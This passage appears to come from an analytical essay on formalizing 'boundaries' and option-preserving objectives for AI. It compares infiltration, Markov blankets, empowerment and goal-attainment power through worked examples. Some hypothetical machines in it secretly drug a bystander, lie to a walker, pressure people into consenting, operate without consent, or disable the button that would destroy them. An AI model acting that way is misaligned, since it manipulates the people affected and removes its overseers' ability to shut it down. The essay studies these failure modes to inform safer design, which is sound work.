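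In an earlier version of the idea, which Lakin (2023) collected in *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, a "night watchman" AI would guarantee everyone's basic security and do nothing else. Its objective is roughly

$$U = \min_i\, \min\big(-\text{violation}_i,\; -\text{shortfall}_i\big)$$

where the violation is the extent to which anyone or anything breaches person i's boundary, and the shortfall is how far the person is from a minimum level of natural resources. Since only the lowest score counts, no benefit to others can make up for a severe violation. But if one person has already suffered a violation that the watchman cannot undo, it has no reason to prevent milder violations of everybody else.

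The formula lists resources separately because people can have intact boundaries and still lack resources. Dalrymple agreed with Lakin that a designer would have to specify clean air and clean water too. According to an explanation Lakin quotes, the plan might protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

A commenter on Lakin's compilation doubted that any finite list of prohibitions would be enough. In their example, an AI system automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, though the system has crossed nobody's boundary. Lakin replied that if the system had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That answer works only if the system made such a promise and promises count as part of a person's boundary, and neither infiltration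 nor the decision rule counts them.

### Boundaries that move

A machine has to find a boundary before it can respect it. Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that Markov blankets cannot locate the boundary of anything that moves in response to its surroundings. A Markov blanket is normally a fixed set of variables in a model. Suppose the variables describe what is happening in each part of a flat, and a person may walk into the kitchen or the bedroom depending on what they hear. A blanket drawn around the kitchen contains the person in some histories but not in others. One drawn around both rooms always contains the person, but it also contains the furniture. The model could include a variable that represents the person wherever they go, but whoever built the model would have to find the person first to define that variable.

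John Wentworth replied that the blanket can be any quantity calculated from the state of the world, not just variables already in the model. One example is the temperature of the person's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and withdrew the general form of the argument, and the post's title now ends with "Unless they're non-causal". However, Demski pointed out that quantities defined this way may have no clear place in a diagram of causes and effects. Critch's definition needs causes and effects to tell perceptions from actions.

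In an older philosophical debate, Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) traced how the Markov blanket, a statistical tool for making inferences, came to be treated as the physical boundary between an agent and its environment. Their paper, *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argued that researchers had confused the two. A reply, *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), added that living things constantly destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so a stable blanket is not a feature of organisms.

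Beck and Ramstead (2025) answered part of this criticism in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* with an algorithm that labels each small element of a system as inside, boundary or environment, and lets the labels change over time. In a simulation of a burning fuse, the algorithm most often labeled the flame as an object that travels along the fuse, although the material in it is always changing. In a simulated cell, it gave the membrane and the nucleus separate labels.

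The algorithm did not always find a single answer. One test used Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls in which a ball that strikes one end sends another flying from the other end. The top-ranked solution labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. The second-ranked solution labelled the still balls as the boundary, with an object on one side and the environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead concede that almost any system contains a huge number of Markov blankets, so they choose the ones that give the simplest description of the whole system. They say the resulting labels are useful for prediction but have no deeper significance. Their version also assumes simple linear dynamics, and they warn against relying on it to predict what a system will do.

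A preference for simple descriptions is risky if the purpose is to detect intrusions. In the breached lamp example, the hand follows the lamp and ignores the person. An algorithm could reasonably reclassify the hand as part of the environment, and infiltration would then fall from 1 bit to zero. The more completely a machine took over someone's body, the more reason there would be to draw the boundary somewhere else.

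Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, tried to find agents in unlabelled simulation data. The program groups variables that carry information about one another, then tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing for a small leak. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. The program soon merged agents that interacted or shared resources. It also counted physically separate solar panels as a single agent because they all responded to the sun in the same way. It might likewise merge a patient and a carer who do everything together, and then nothing that passed between them would count as a boundary crossing.

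Zarncke's method does not yet work on real-world data, and it is particularly hard to apply to people because it requires observing what goes on inside an agent. Measuring infiltration also requires this, since V appears in the formula. To measure exactly whether anyone is intruding on a person's thoughts, an observer would have to read them, which is itself exfiltration.

There is little other formal or experimental work from 2025 or 2026. *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), an unsigned working draft, proposes looking for boundaries at bottlenecks in the flow of information but reports no experiments. All of this research is about locating boundaries rather than training a machine to respect them, so there are no results to compare with the grid-world tests of empowerment. According to a summary by Lakin, Demski would like a mathematical definition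 of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary", which is closer to what a designer needs than a measure of how much has leaked.

### Which histories, and how long is a step?

Infiltration also depends on φ, the distribution over histories, and there is no obvious way to choose it. If the lamp never changes in these histories, the electrode carries no information and infiltration is zero, even though the wire is still in place. In a world where very little happens, almost any region can seem to have a perfect boundary.

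The score for an intrusion also depends on how often it happens. Suppose that, instead of tying the person's hand down permanently, someone holds it down at random moments without the person noticing. Infiltration is 0.5 bits if this happens half the time and 0.04 bits if it happens at one moment in a hundred. If it happens at every moment, infiltration is zero, because conditional mutual information measures how much the environment's interference varies, and constant interference does not vary.

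A possible remedy is to intervene instead of only watching. An experimenter who switches the lamp on and off, or disconnects the wire, can learn what the hand would do in situations that rarely arise on their own. Google DeepMind (2022) similarly proposed defining agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change, and gave an experimental procedure for finding them. Intervening makes φ less important, but the designer must still judge which interventions to try. With people, many informative interventions would themselves violate their boundaries, so the experimenter would need a reliable simulation.

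Time causes a similar difficulty. Critch's formulas assume a single clock for the whole world. The researcher Scott Garrabrant, who otherwise admired the post, thought this was wrong, and Dalrymple called a single global clock "clearly inadequate", preferring an ordering that records only which events can influence which others. Critch left the length of a time step for later work and doubted that it was crucial, but it changes the result in the lamp example. If an observer records the intact system only at every second step, light can pass from the lamp through the eye to the mind between records. The observer then finds 1 bit of infiltration in a person nobody has touched, the same as for the electrode.

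Garrabrant also questioned dividing the boundary into actions and perceptions, since some parts may belong to both or neither. For example, when two people shake hands, the pressure on each palm is partly an action and partly a perception. Critch proposed using the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing credit among contributors, to assign each feature to the side that controls it more. Garrabrant found this too approximate.

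### Boundaries set by law or custom

Critch suspects that many kinds of living system would develop norms of respecting boundaries, because different observers can check a boundary without agreeing on preferences. He labels this as speculation. The idea is most plausible for cell membranes and skin.

It is much less plausible for the fence around a yard. Light, sound and the neighbours' cats all cross the fence, and the yard would still belong to its owner without one. Walking across the lawn is trespass because of property law. A commenter on Dalrymple's exchange with Lakin made this point about property rights and the sovereignty of communities, whose definitions vary with culture, local law and custom.

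The same commenter found hard cases even for the body. Few people would call breathing out carbon dioxide near someone a violation, but it is hard to say how much of which substance would be. It is also unclear when a fetus or a baby acquires a boundary of its own, or whether euthanasia always violates one. Another commenter, under Critch's post, asked about a dying person who gradually loses agency over several years.

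A boundary that comes in degrees would suit some of these cases. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) assigns every point in space a density between 0 and 1, based on how independent the inside is from the outside, instead of treating a blanket as either present or absent. A baby's boundary could then strengthen gradually. But the density does not determine how strong a boundary must be before a machine should protect it, and a newborn surely deserves at least as much protection as an adult.

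The commenter on Dalrymple's exchange saw an advantage in accepting that people choose some boundaries. Designers could then build systems that enforce the boundaries the law already protects, instead of waiting for a theory that derives them all from the flow of information. Such a system would be easier to introduce but would inherit the law's mistakes, including its failure to protect anyone it does not recognise.

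## Is preserving someone's options the same as respecting their boundary?

Preserving someone's options overlaps with respecting their boundary, but the two are not the same. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect the world, while infiltration measures how much the world affects their thoughts and actions without going through their senses. A machine can change either measure without changing the other, and some familiar wrongs leave both unchanged.

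### Outward and inward influence

Empowerment depends on how the surroundings respond to the person, and infiltration on how the person responds to the surroundings. This comparison follows from the two definitions and is not a published result. For example, a person's raised hand might set off a motion sensor that rings a bell. If a stranger disconnects the sensor, empowerment falls from 1 bit to zero, because raising the hand no longer does anything. Infiltration stays at zero, because the person still sees, thinks and moves as before. If the stranger leaves the sensor connected but wires the person's arm to an electrode that follows a randomly flickering lamp, infiltration rises to 1 bit. Empowerment stays at 1 bit, because it is calculated as if the person could choose the action freely, and it measures only what the action would lead to.

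An agent can even have a very secure boundary and very few options. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, points out that people can hardly shoot someone who is a thousand miles away. A person alone on an island is safe in this sense, but has lost every option that depends on other people. Lakin describes an agent that tends to survive as one that can "control how the environment affects it" and also how it affects the environment.

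### A device that changes decisions

The two measures are most closely related when something interferes between a person's decision and its result. Suppose a person is equally likely to decide yes or no, and presses one of two buttons to carry out the decision. A stranger attaches a device to their hand that makes it press the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, at random. The outcome S now says less about the decision D:

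$$I(D; S) = 1 - H(0.1) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Without the device, this figure is 1 bit. Empowerment measured from the button press is still 1 bit, because each button works perfectly. Infiltration is 0.47 bits, because to predict the hand, an observer who knows the decision also has to know what the device is doing. The device adds exactly as much information about the hand as the decision loses.

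This follows from a general rule about the uncertainty in any action:

$$H(A) = \underbrace{I(D; A)}_{\text{the person's decision}} + \underbrace{I(E; A \mid D)}_{\text{infiltration}} + \underbrace{H(A \mid D, E)}_{\text{chance}}$$

Here A is the action, E is the environment and D is everything about the person that could help predict the action. If the total stays the same, whatever the environment contributes reduces the share left for the person and chance.

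The result also depends on where the designer thinks an action begins. If the action is the button press, the device has tampered with it, so the 0.47-bit loss counts as infiltration. If the action is the nerve signal that leaves the brain, the device is part of the environment, so infiltration is zero and the same loss reduces empowerment to 0.53 bits. In the grid worlds of Yang and colleagues, an action is a command such as "step left", so freezing a bystander counts as a loss of empowerment. If the action were the movement of the bystander's body, the same freeze would count as interference with the action itself.

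The table gives the results in bits as the device changes more decisions. Goal-attainment power covers two goals, with ζ = 2, and the person does not know about the device.

| Decisions the device changes | Information from decision to outcome | Infiltration | Empowerment from the button press | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.70 |
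| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 1 | Minus infinity |

When the device changes every decision, all three information measures return to their original values, much as the score stayed the same when the wires were swapped on the two-button device in the earlier example. Only goal-attainment power shows that something is wrong. But goal-attainment power would also fall to 0.70 bits if the person's own hand trembled and pressed the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, so it does not distinguish intrusion from clumsiness.

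Few people have compared channel capacity and boundaries directly, but Alex K. Chen does in a comment under Lakin's post about microplastics that damage cell membranes. When a boundary weakens, Chen writes, "the organism's channel capacity is reduced by the extra noise". The comment gives no formula. In the button example, Chen's claim holds if the channel begins at the decision, but not if it begins at the button press.

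### Seven test cases

The next table compares empowerment, infiltration and wellbeing (the person's value function). The entries for these measures follow from their definitions. The last column gives a common moral judgement, which some people would dispute.

| Case | Empowerment | Infiltration | Wellbeing | Boundary violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger locks a public door | Falls | None | Falls if the person needed the door | No, though it may be wrong |
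| A rival buys the last ticket | Falls | None | Falls if the person wanted it | No |
| A scanner secretly reads someone's thoughts | Unchanged | None, but exfiltration rises | Unchanged if nothing comes of it | Yes |
| Someone slips a person a drug that makes them agreeable | Unchanged | Rises | Rises or falls | Yes |
| Someone misleads a person with a plausible lie | Unchanged | None | Rises or falls | Many would say yes |
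| A rescuer drags an unwilling person out of a fire | Rises | Rises | Usually rises | Yes, perhaps with good reason |
| A surgeon removes a tumour with the patient's consent | Falls under anaesthetic, then rises | Rises | Rises | No |

A machine that treated every lasting loss of empowerment as a boundary violation would count the locked door and the last ticket as violations, though they intrude on nobody. It would allow the scan, the drug, the lie and the forced rescue. Infiltration is a better measure, but using it would still allow the scan and the lie, and would wrongly count the surgery as a violation. Wellbeing depends on outcomes, so a machine that used it as the measure could allow the drug, the lie and the rescue. These are deliberately awkward cases, so they don't show how often the measures would give different results in everyday life.

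Whether the drug counts as infiltration depends on how the designer defines perception. Anything a person swallows touches the stomach lining before it affects the brain. If the designer counts the chemistry there as perception, the drug entered by a permitted route and infiltration is zero. Infiltration rises only if perception is limited to what the senses normally detect.

A detailed brain scan takes away none of a person's options, but it could make the person easier to control. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin argues that other agents are sovereign from an observer's point of view only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their internal state. An observer who had the scan and could simulate the brain could work out in advance how the person would respond to anything. The person's empowerment wouldn't change, because it depends on what they could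 do, not on whether anyone can predict what they will do.

A reply under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, which another participant attributes to David Dalrymple, gives verdicts on several similar cases. It defines piercing a boundary as making a simplified model of the person less accurate than it would otherwise have been. By this test, withholding a cure from a dying person is definitely not a violation, because failing to help changes nothing. Giving someone free food probably isn't one either, as long as they have the usual control over whether to accept it.

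According to the reply, encasing a house in concrete with someone inside is probably a violation, because a model of a typical person includes the ability to walk to nearby streets. Infiltration alone would not make it a violation, since the concrete leaves the person's senses, thoughts and movements intact. This reasoning in effect makes a normal amount of control over one's whereabouts part of the boundary. Yet destroying all of someone's food is almost surely not a violation, according to the same reply. It is hard to see why the reasoning doesn't apply there too, since losing all their food also takes away most of what a typical person can do.

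### Who is entitled to the last ticket?

A lawful purchase and a theft can reduce a person's empowerment by the same amount. If a person can take any of four trains, a rival who buys the last ticket for one of them reduces the person's empowerment from 2 bits to 1.58. A thief who takes the ticket for that train from the person's bag causes the same reduction. Infiltration is zero in both cases, unless the designer counts the bag as part of the person.

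The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, drawing on Immanuel Kant, tries to separate such cases without relying on harm. As Wright (2022) explains in *Kantian Freedom as “Purposiveness”*, Ripstein distinguishes interfering with a person's purposes from interfering with their ability to choose purposes for the means they have. A shopper who buys the last quart of milk spoils someone else's plans but does not wrong them, because the other person can still decide what to do with their own money. The purchase changes only the context in which they choose.

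Wright objects that the purchase does limit what the other person can choose. Someone who has no milk and no way to get any can wish for milk in their coffee, but cannot rationally choose to have it. Wright thinks the purchase seems innocent because of background assumptions about who is entitled to what. Using freedom to explain those entitlements would then be circular. A designer who hopes to derive respect for boundaries from a count of options faces the same problem, because some rule about who owns the ticket has to come from outside the count.

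### Harmless intrusions

Concern for wellbeing doesn't rule out intrusions that do no harm. In *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, Douglas (2025) gives the example of a doctor who injects someone with an effective vaccine that has no side effects, without their consent or knowledge. The doctor means well, but Douglas holds that the doctor has still infringed the person's right against interference with their body, though perhaps justifiably. Ripstein gives a similar example, in which a dentist secretly fluoridates the teeth of a campaigner against fluoride.

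A considerate machine would have a reason to give the injection, because it raises the person's expected wellbeing. A machine that maximised empowerment would too, since healthy people can do more.

Harmless intrusions are central to a philosophical dispute about what the state may forbid. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Ripstein argues that anyone who accepts John Stuart Mill's remark that "over his body and mind, the individual is sovereign" should stop using harm as the test, because harm doesn't explain a familiar class of wrongs. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) describes critics who go further and say that accepting sovereignty makes any appeal to harm unnecessary.

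Infiltration fits these cases better because it depends on the route an influence takes. Douglas reaches a similar position without using information theory. On this minimal account, a person trespasses on someone's body by touching it, or by significantly altering it other than through the target's psychology. Neither is trespass if the target has waived the right, for example by consenting, or has forfeited it. This exception lets the account classify surgery correctly, whereas infiltration does not.

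Douglas uses the example of an escaped lion to show that it matters how an effect reaches someone. Ingrid truthfully warns Jarvis that the lion is nearby, and his stress hormones rise, which prepares him to run. She has significantly altered his body but does not seem to have trespassed on it. She would have trespassed if she had caused the same rise by releasing a gas. Infiltration distinguishes the two cases in the same way, because the warning passes through Jarvis's hearing and understanding and the gas does not.

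However, the senses can also carry influences that bypass a person's judgement. In another of Douglas's examples, someone shines flashing lights at a sleeping guest. The lights reach the guest's brain through his closed eyelids and cause a small seizure that makes his foot twitch. In a third example, the sound of frying onions makes a sleeping woman produce more saliva. Douglas sees little moral difference between these acts and using magnets to produce the same effects. But infiltration is zero for the lights and the onions, because both arrive through the senses.

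Douglas considers two ways to widen the account. One is to count any influence that the target finds hard to resist, but then Ingrid's warning would probably count as wrong, since Jarvis could hardly stop his hormones from rising. The other is to count influences that work regardless of the target's reasons. The warning would then be acceptable, because Jarvis would probably have stayed calm if he had known the lion was a tame cub, but wearing perfume on a date might count as wrong. Douglas leaves the problem open and notes that it affects many commercial techniques, including random rewards in computer games and the smell of baking in supermarkets.

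### Lies, threats and settled preferences

Lies are harder still to detect, because they work through the person's own reasoning. Suppose a path forks, with a park to the left and a river to the right, and a walker is equally likely to want either. A machine falsely tells the walker that the way to the river has flooded. Nine times out of ten, a walker who wants the river believes this and goes to the park instead. Both paths are still open, so empowerment is still 1 bit. The lie reached the walker through their hearing, so infiltration is zero. Critch's decision rule also predicts the walker accurately, because the walker would normally avoid a path after a flood warning.

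Effective empowerment does fall, because the walker now goes left 95 per cent of the time and their choice carries only 0.29 bits instead of 1. But it is not a good test for manipulation, because a true warning that changed the walker's behaviour in the same way would lower it just as much. So would a settled preference, for example if the walker went to the park 95 per cent of the time because they loved it.

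A machine could also manipulate the walker without lowering the score. Suppose it tosses a coin each day to decide which path to lie about, and the walker always believes it. The machine determines every choice the walker makes, but the walker still goes left half the time and right half the time, so effective empowerment is still 1 bit. It would be zero if the calculation treated what the machine said as already known.

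Goal-attainment power does better in this example. With two goals and ζ = 2, the walker who loves the park keeps the full 1 bit, because they would reach the river if they wanted to. The misled walker would always reach the park when they wanted to, but the river only 10 per cent of the time, so their score is log₂(1 + 0.01), or about 0.01 bits. A true flood warning doesn't lower the score, because the river was already out of reach. But this works only for lies about how to reach a goal. If the machine persuades the walker that rivers are dull, they could still get to the river if they wanted to, so the score doesn't change.

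The *Positive and Negative Liberty* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old disagreement over whether liberty is about how many doors are open to a person or more about "going through the right doors for the right reasons". This helps explain these results. Empowerment fits the first view, so it doesn't change when someone misleads a person about which door to take.

Advertising raises the same problem for boundaries. According to the reply attributed to Dalrymple, an ordinary speech act does not pierce a boundary, and neither does offering a bad trade to someone who will accept it because of an advertisement they have just seen. Whether showing them the advertisement pierces their boundary is a "maybe". It uses a permitted channel if its effect resembles that of ordinary human contact, but an unprecedentedly powerful stimulus would be a violation. The reply nevertheless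 describes existing advertising as already "pretty bad", calls this a weak point of the boundaries concept, and states that preventing psychological harm requires additional criteria.

Threats also reach a person through the senses, but they do reduce that person's options. In Wright's example, a gunman orders someone to dance. Ripstein would say the gunman has chosen for the victim. Wright replies that nobody can make another person adopt a goal. The victim dances to avoid being shot, and the gunman wrongs them by restricting their options, since they can no longer stand still safely.

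Even so, the victim's empowerment over a single step can remain at 1 bit. Before the threat, the victim could dance or stand still, unharmed either way. Now the victim can either dance unharmed or stand still and be shot. There are still two possible outcomes, and empowerment doesn't measure how bad they are. The loss appears only over a longer horizon, which includes everything the victim could no longer do after being shot.

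### The case for using options as a proxy

A defender of option-based measures could accept all of this and still argue that options are the best practical sign of autonomy. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* connects boundaries to autonomy, which it describes as the ability to make decisions. It cites the Belmont Report, the American statement of principles for research on human subjects, as a model of how a powerful non-human institution should treat people. Nobody can directly observe whether a decision is someone's own, but an observer can often see whether people can still leave, refuse or do something else.

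Empowerment is also easier to measure than infiltration, because measuring it doesn't require access to the person's thoughts. Like infiltration, it doesn't depend on the person's preferences.

There is also a mathematical reason to care about empowerment. If a person's decisions affect the world only through their actions, then

$$I(D; S) \;\le\; I(A; S) \;\le\; \text{empowerment}$$

A standard result in information theory is that passing information through an extra stage cannot increase it, so empowerment is an upper limit on how much a person's decisions can determine what happens. If it falls to zero, none of their decisions affects the outcomes being measured. Destroying empowerment therefore removes the control that autonomy normally involves, although preserving it does not guarantee autonomy.

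In practice, many serious intrusions also reduce the victim's options. A kidnapper locks the victim in, a thief takes things the victim could have used, and a blackmailer threatens to punish refusal. A machine that preserved everyone's empowerment over a long enough period would have a reason to avoid all of these, even if nobody had defined kidnapping or theft for it.

Considering an agent's options can also help when the route of an influence reveals little about whether it violated a boundary. A participant in the discussion of agent membranes asks whether a virus that infects a cell has violated the cell's boundary. The cell generally lets viruses in, as it does nutrients, rather than having its membrane broken through. The participant cannot see how to distinguish viruses from nutrients without referring to preferences. Empowerment may distinguish them, because an infected cell loses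 control of its own machinery, while a fed cell keeps or gains control.

### Paternalism

The first objection to treating option preservation as a proxy for respecting boundaries is that people sometimes choose to give options up. A paternalist interferes with someone for what the paternalist believes is their own good. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Luck (2024) quotes in *Freedom, AI and God*, calls this "an exemplar of domination". Option-based machines assume that having more options is better than having fewer, and they may act on that assumption against a person's will. They still seem less paternalistic than most machines, because they need no view about which goals are good for that person.

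Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of dying without an operation. With it, they could attain any of 64 goals, a goal-attainment power of 6 bits. If the machine offers the operation and lets the patient decide, they can attain any of those 64 goals by accepting, or the goal of avoiding the operation by refusing. That makes 65 goals, or 6.02 bits. Because the option to refuse adds a little power, asking scores slightly higher than forcing at the moment of the offer.

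This changes once the machine looks ahead. If the patient refuses, they will probably soon be dead, with no options at all. Unless refusal is very unlikely, the expected loss from asking is far greater than the 0.02 bits gained, so the machine has a reason to operate without consent. It values the patient's ability to refuse but has an incentive to stop them from refusing. A rule against boundary violations would forbid operating without consent, however many options the operation saved.

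That rule has a drawback too. Someone who pulls a child out of the path of a car has not obtained valid consent, and hardly anyone would want them to wait for it. A machine whose only duty was to respect boundaries would be free to let a sick person die while it held the cure. One participant in the membranes discussion questioned whether this could be right if the cure would stop the disease from breaching the person's boundary. Preserving options gives a machine a reason to help in both cases, so it covers a duty that non-interference leaves out.

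### Options at another's mercy

Pettit's theory of freedom raises a further objection that applies even if the machine never interferes with anyone. In the passages Luck quotes, Pettit says that freedom requires the absence of a master, "even one who gives you great latitude or leeway in your choices". A horse is not free even when its rider lets it go wherever it likes, because the rider could pull on the reins at any time. For Pettit, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that the other has no control over the interference.

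Measures of options depend on what the machine will do, not on what it could do. Suppose a person can walk through any of four open doors, and a machine holds the only keys. If the machine never locks the doors, the person's goal-attainment power is 2 bits, the same as if they held the keys. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the machine will lock all four before the person reaches them, that power falls to 1.97 bits. Pettit would say that the machine dominates the person in both cases. Lowering the chance that it locks the doors makes the person safer but doesn't reduce its power over them.

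Effective empowerment has the same limitation, because it doesn't depend on whether someone else could take the person's influence away. Infiltration has it too, because it is zero when a machine could invade a person's body at any moment but never does.

Robert Sparrow, whom Luck replies to, argues that even a friendly super-intelligent AI would dominate people. The AI might ask people what they want and do it, as a good government does. But Sparrow holds that the ultimate check on a government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and he doubts that people could overthrow such an AI. Luck responds that the same argument would give people a reason to want God not to exist, because even a perfectly good God would have the power to interfere without their control. Anyone who would welcome such a God therefore has to reject part of Sparrow's argument.

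An option-based objective could itself create the situation that worries Sparrow. When Heitzig and Potham's proposed machine disables the button that would destroy it, the person's long-term score rises, but they lose their only way to get rid of the machine permanently.

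## What would have to be added to an option-based objective to make it respect boundaries?

An objective that rewards a machine for people's options would need at least five additions to come close to respecting boundaries. It would have to give the machine no credit for raising anyone's options above their starting level, and set a floor for each person below which the machine could not push them, whatever others gained. It would also have to measure power from people's decisions as well as their actions, keep infiltration below a limit, and relax these rules for anyone who consented.

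One example can show the effect of each addition. A user and a bystander share a workshop, and each starts with 2 bits of goal-attainment power. The user can reliably complete any of four projects. The bystander has tools for 16 projects but is so distracted by their missing cat that they complete the one they want only half the time. With the exponent ζ set to 2, the bystander's power is log₂(16 × 0.5²), or 2 bits.

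A machine that works for the user has four choices. It can do nothing. It can take half the bystander's tools and give them to the user, which leaves the user with 5 bits of power and the bystander with 1. It can make new tools, which takes longer and raises the user only to 3 bits. Or it can secretly put a calming drug in the bystander's tea. The bystander then completes their chosen project 71 per cent of the time, so their power rises to 3 bits. The drug also makes them agreeable enough to lend the user some tools, which raises the user to 4 bits.

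| Action | Power (user, bystander) | User's power alone | Sum | Sum capped at 2 bits each | Heitzig and Potham's aggregate (ξ = 1) | User's power, with a 2-bit floor for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Take the bystander's tools | 5, 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0.91 | Ruled out |
| Make new tools | 3, 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1.42 | 3 |
| Drug the bystander | 4, 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2.42 | 4 |

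A machine that maximises the user's power takes the tools. One that maximises the sum uses the drug. Without the drug, it would take the tools, because 6 is more than 5.

### Caps and floors

The capped sum applies the no-negative-change formula from considerate reinforcement learning to power instead of value functions. Under this formula, taking the tools scores lowest, because the user's gain no longer makes up for the bystander's loss. But making new tools scores no higher than doing nothing, so the designer has to add a separate reward for helping the user.

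The result then depends on the weight, w, that the designer gives the capped sum. If the machine's score is the user's uncapped power plus w times the capped sum, taking the tools scores 5 + 3w and making new ones scores 3 + 4w, so the machine leaves the bystander's tools alone only if w is above 2. With an uncapped sum, the weight on the bystander's power must also be above 2. Yang and colleagues, who tried an uncapped sum with equal weights, say that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

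If the objective sets a floor on each person's power, it doesn't need weights. The machine picks the action that gives the user the most power, but only from actions that leave everyone with at least their starting 2 bits. It therefore can't take the tools, however much the user would gain.

Heitzig and Potham's aggregate gives weaker protection if the designer uses it as a lower limit and lets the machine serve the user within that limit. At a single moment, doing nothing scores 1.00 and taking the tools scores 0.91, so the limit rules out taking them. But taking slightly fewer tools and leaving the bystander with 1.1 bits scores 1.01, so the machine could still cut the bystander from the equivalent of four options to about two.

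A strict floor has the opposite problem. It would forbid too much, because ordinary actions such as joining a queue or buying the last ticket slightly reduce other people's options. The designer could allow each action to reduce a person's empowerment by up to 0.1 bits, but ten such actions could then remove a whole bit, unless the machine measured every loss from the same starting point.

A floor can also be impossible to satisfy. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that long-term human power never decrease, or never fall below its initial level, and note that this might make the machine's problem infeasible. Bad luck alone can cause this. In their formula, a future that is equally likely to score 0 or 4 has a long-term power of 0.91. If the bad outcome happens, long-term power falls to 0, and the machine may have had no way to prevent it. If each action were instead compared with doing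 nothing, doing nothing would always be permitted, but it can be a terrible choice when the machine is driving a car.

None of these rules excludes the drug. It raises both people's power, so it meets the floor, and the aggregate ranks it first. The capped sum gives it the same score as making new tools, so any extra reward for the user's power would rank the drug higher.

### Measuring from decisions

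The drug increases the bystander's measured power only if the machine bases its measure on the decisions the bystander makes. If it calculates empowerment from the available actions, the bystander has 4 bits with or without the drug, because the calculation doesn't account for their distraction. Goal-attainment power accounts for mistakes, so it can detect a device that makes someone press the wrong button.

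The appendix to Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper sketches a model of how people decide. With some probability a person follows a habit, and otherwise they choose deliberately but imperfectly, guided by beliefs about other people that may be wrong. The parameter β_h describes how reliably they pick the better action, and it can vary with the situation. Heitzig and Potham point out that this gives the machine a reason to create situations in which people choose more reliably. It could, for instance, avoid rushing them.

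The same incentive favours giving the drug. In the workshop, the drug raises the bystander's β_h from about 2.7 to 3.6, which accounts for their entire gain. Measuring from decisions helps the machine detect damage to a person's judgement, but it also rewards the machine for improving that judgement without asking.

Measuring people's judgement can be intrusive. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a machine might estimate β_h from observations, and they cite research on classifying mental workload from recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

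### A limit on infiltration

An infiltration limit would rule out the drug directly, but the designer has to decide how to measure infiltration. Critch's measure misses constant interference, so it would count no infiltration from a machine that drugged the tea every day. A limit of zero on everything that gets in wouldn't work either. Lakin accepts in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* that real boundaries leak, for example when viruses in the air affect people in ways they can't prevent.

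One way round both problems is to imagine that the machine tosses a fair coin to choose between an action and doing nothing. The designer then calculates how much the coin C reveals about the person's next thoughts and actions to someone who already knows their present thoughts, actions and perceptions:

$$\sum_t I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, C \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big) \le \kappa$$

Here V, A and P are the person's inside, actions and perceptions, and κ is the limit. The drugged tea looks and tastes the same, so only the drug in the bystander's blood shows the result of the toss, and infiltration is 1 bit. If the machine takes tools or makes new ones, it changes only the surroundings, and the bystander finds out by looking, so infiltration is zero. With κ at 0.1 bits and a 2-bit floor for each person, the machine makes new tools.

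An option-based objective needs both rules to respect boundaries. With the infiltration limit alone, a machine that maximised the user's power would take the bystander's tools, because taking them gives the user 5 bits of power without infiltrating anyone.

This calculation is an illustration, and none of the work on boundaries described so far has trained an agent with such a limit. The closest tested method removes the agent's reason to interfere rather than forbidding it to. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), the designer marks part of the world as "delicate", and the agent evaluates its plans as if its actions could not change that part.

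In one test, a person stands on a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. When the designer marks the person's position as delicate, the agent plans as if a push would not move the person. Pushing then appears to have no benefit, so the agent takes a longer path.

If the designer of the workshop machine marked the bystander's state of mind as delicate, the machine would calculate its score as if the bystander stayed distracted and kept their tools. Using the drug would then score the same as doing nothing, so the machine would have no incentive to use it. But this method doesn't discourage accidental intrusions. If making new tools released fumes that clouded the bystander's mind, the machine's score would not change.

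### Release by consent

Floors and limits also block things people want. The infiltration limit would stop the machine from giving the bystander a calming drug they had asked for, and would prevent the consensual surgery in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. A floor would stop a machine from helping the traveller at the station board a train, since boarding one means giving up the other three.

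Each person therefore needs a way to lift their own limits. Only they can give that permission, so the user can't agree to the drug for the bystander. Yang and colleagues describe bystanders as people "who never consented to being affected by the system".

Critch and Dalrymple gave no formula for consent. The simplest rule would be for the machine to ask, and to lift the limit for one action if the person says yes. But the machine may benefit from a yes. With Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, it scores 2.42 if the bystander accepts the drug, compared with 1.42 for making new tools if they refuse. It therefore has a reason to ask repeatedly, or to wait to ask until the bystander is tired.

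The designer could mark the bystander's answer as delicate, so that the machine plans as if the way it asks has no effect on the answer. This would remove its reason to apply pressure, but also its reason to explain the drug clearly. Consent also means little if the machine can lie about what it is offering, for example by calling the drug a vitamin.

### When the machine lies instead

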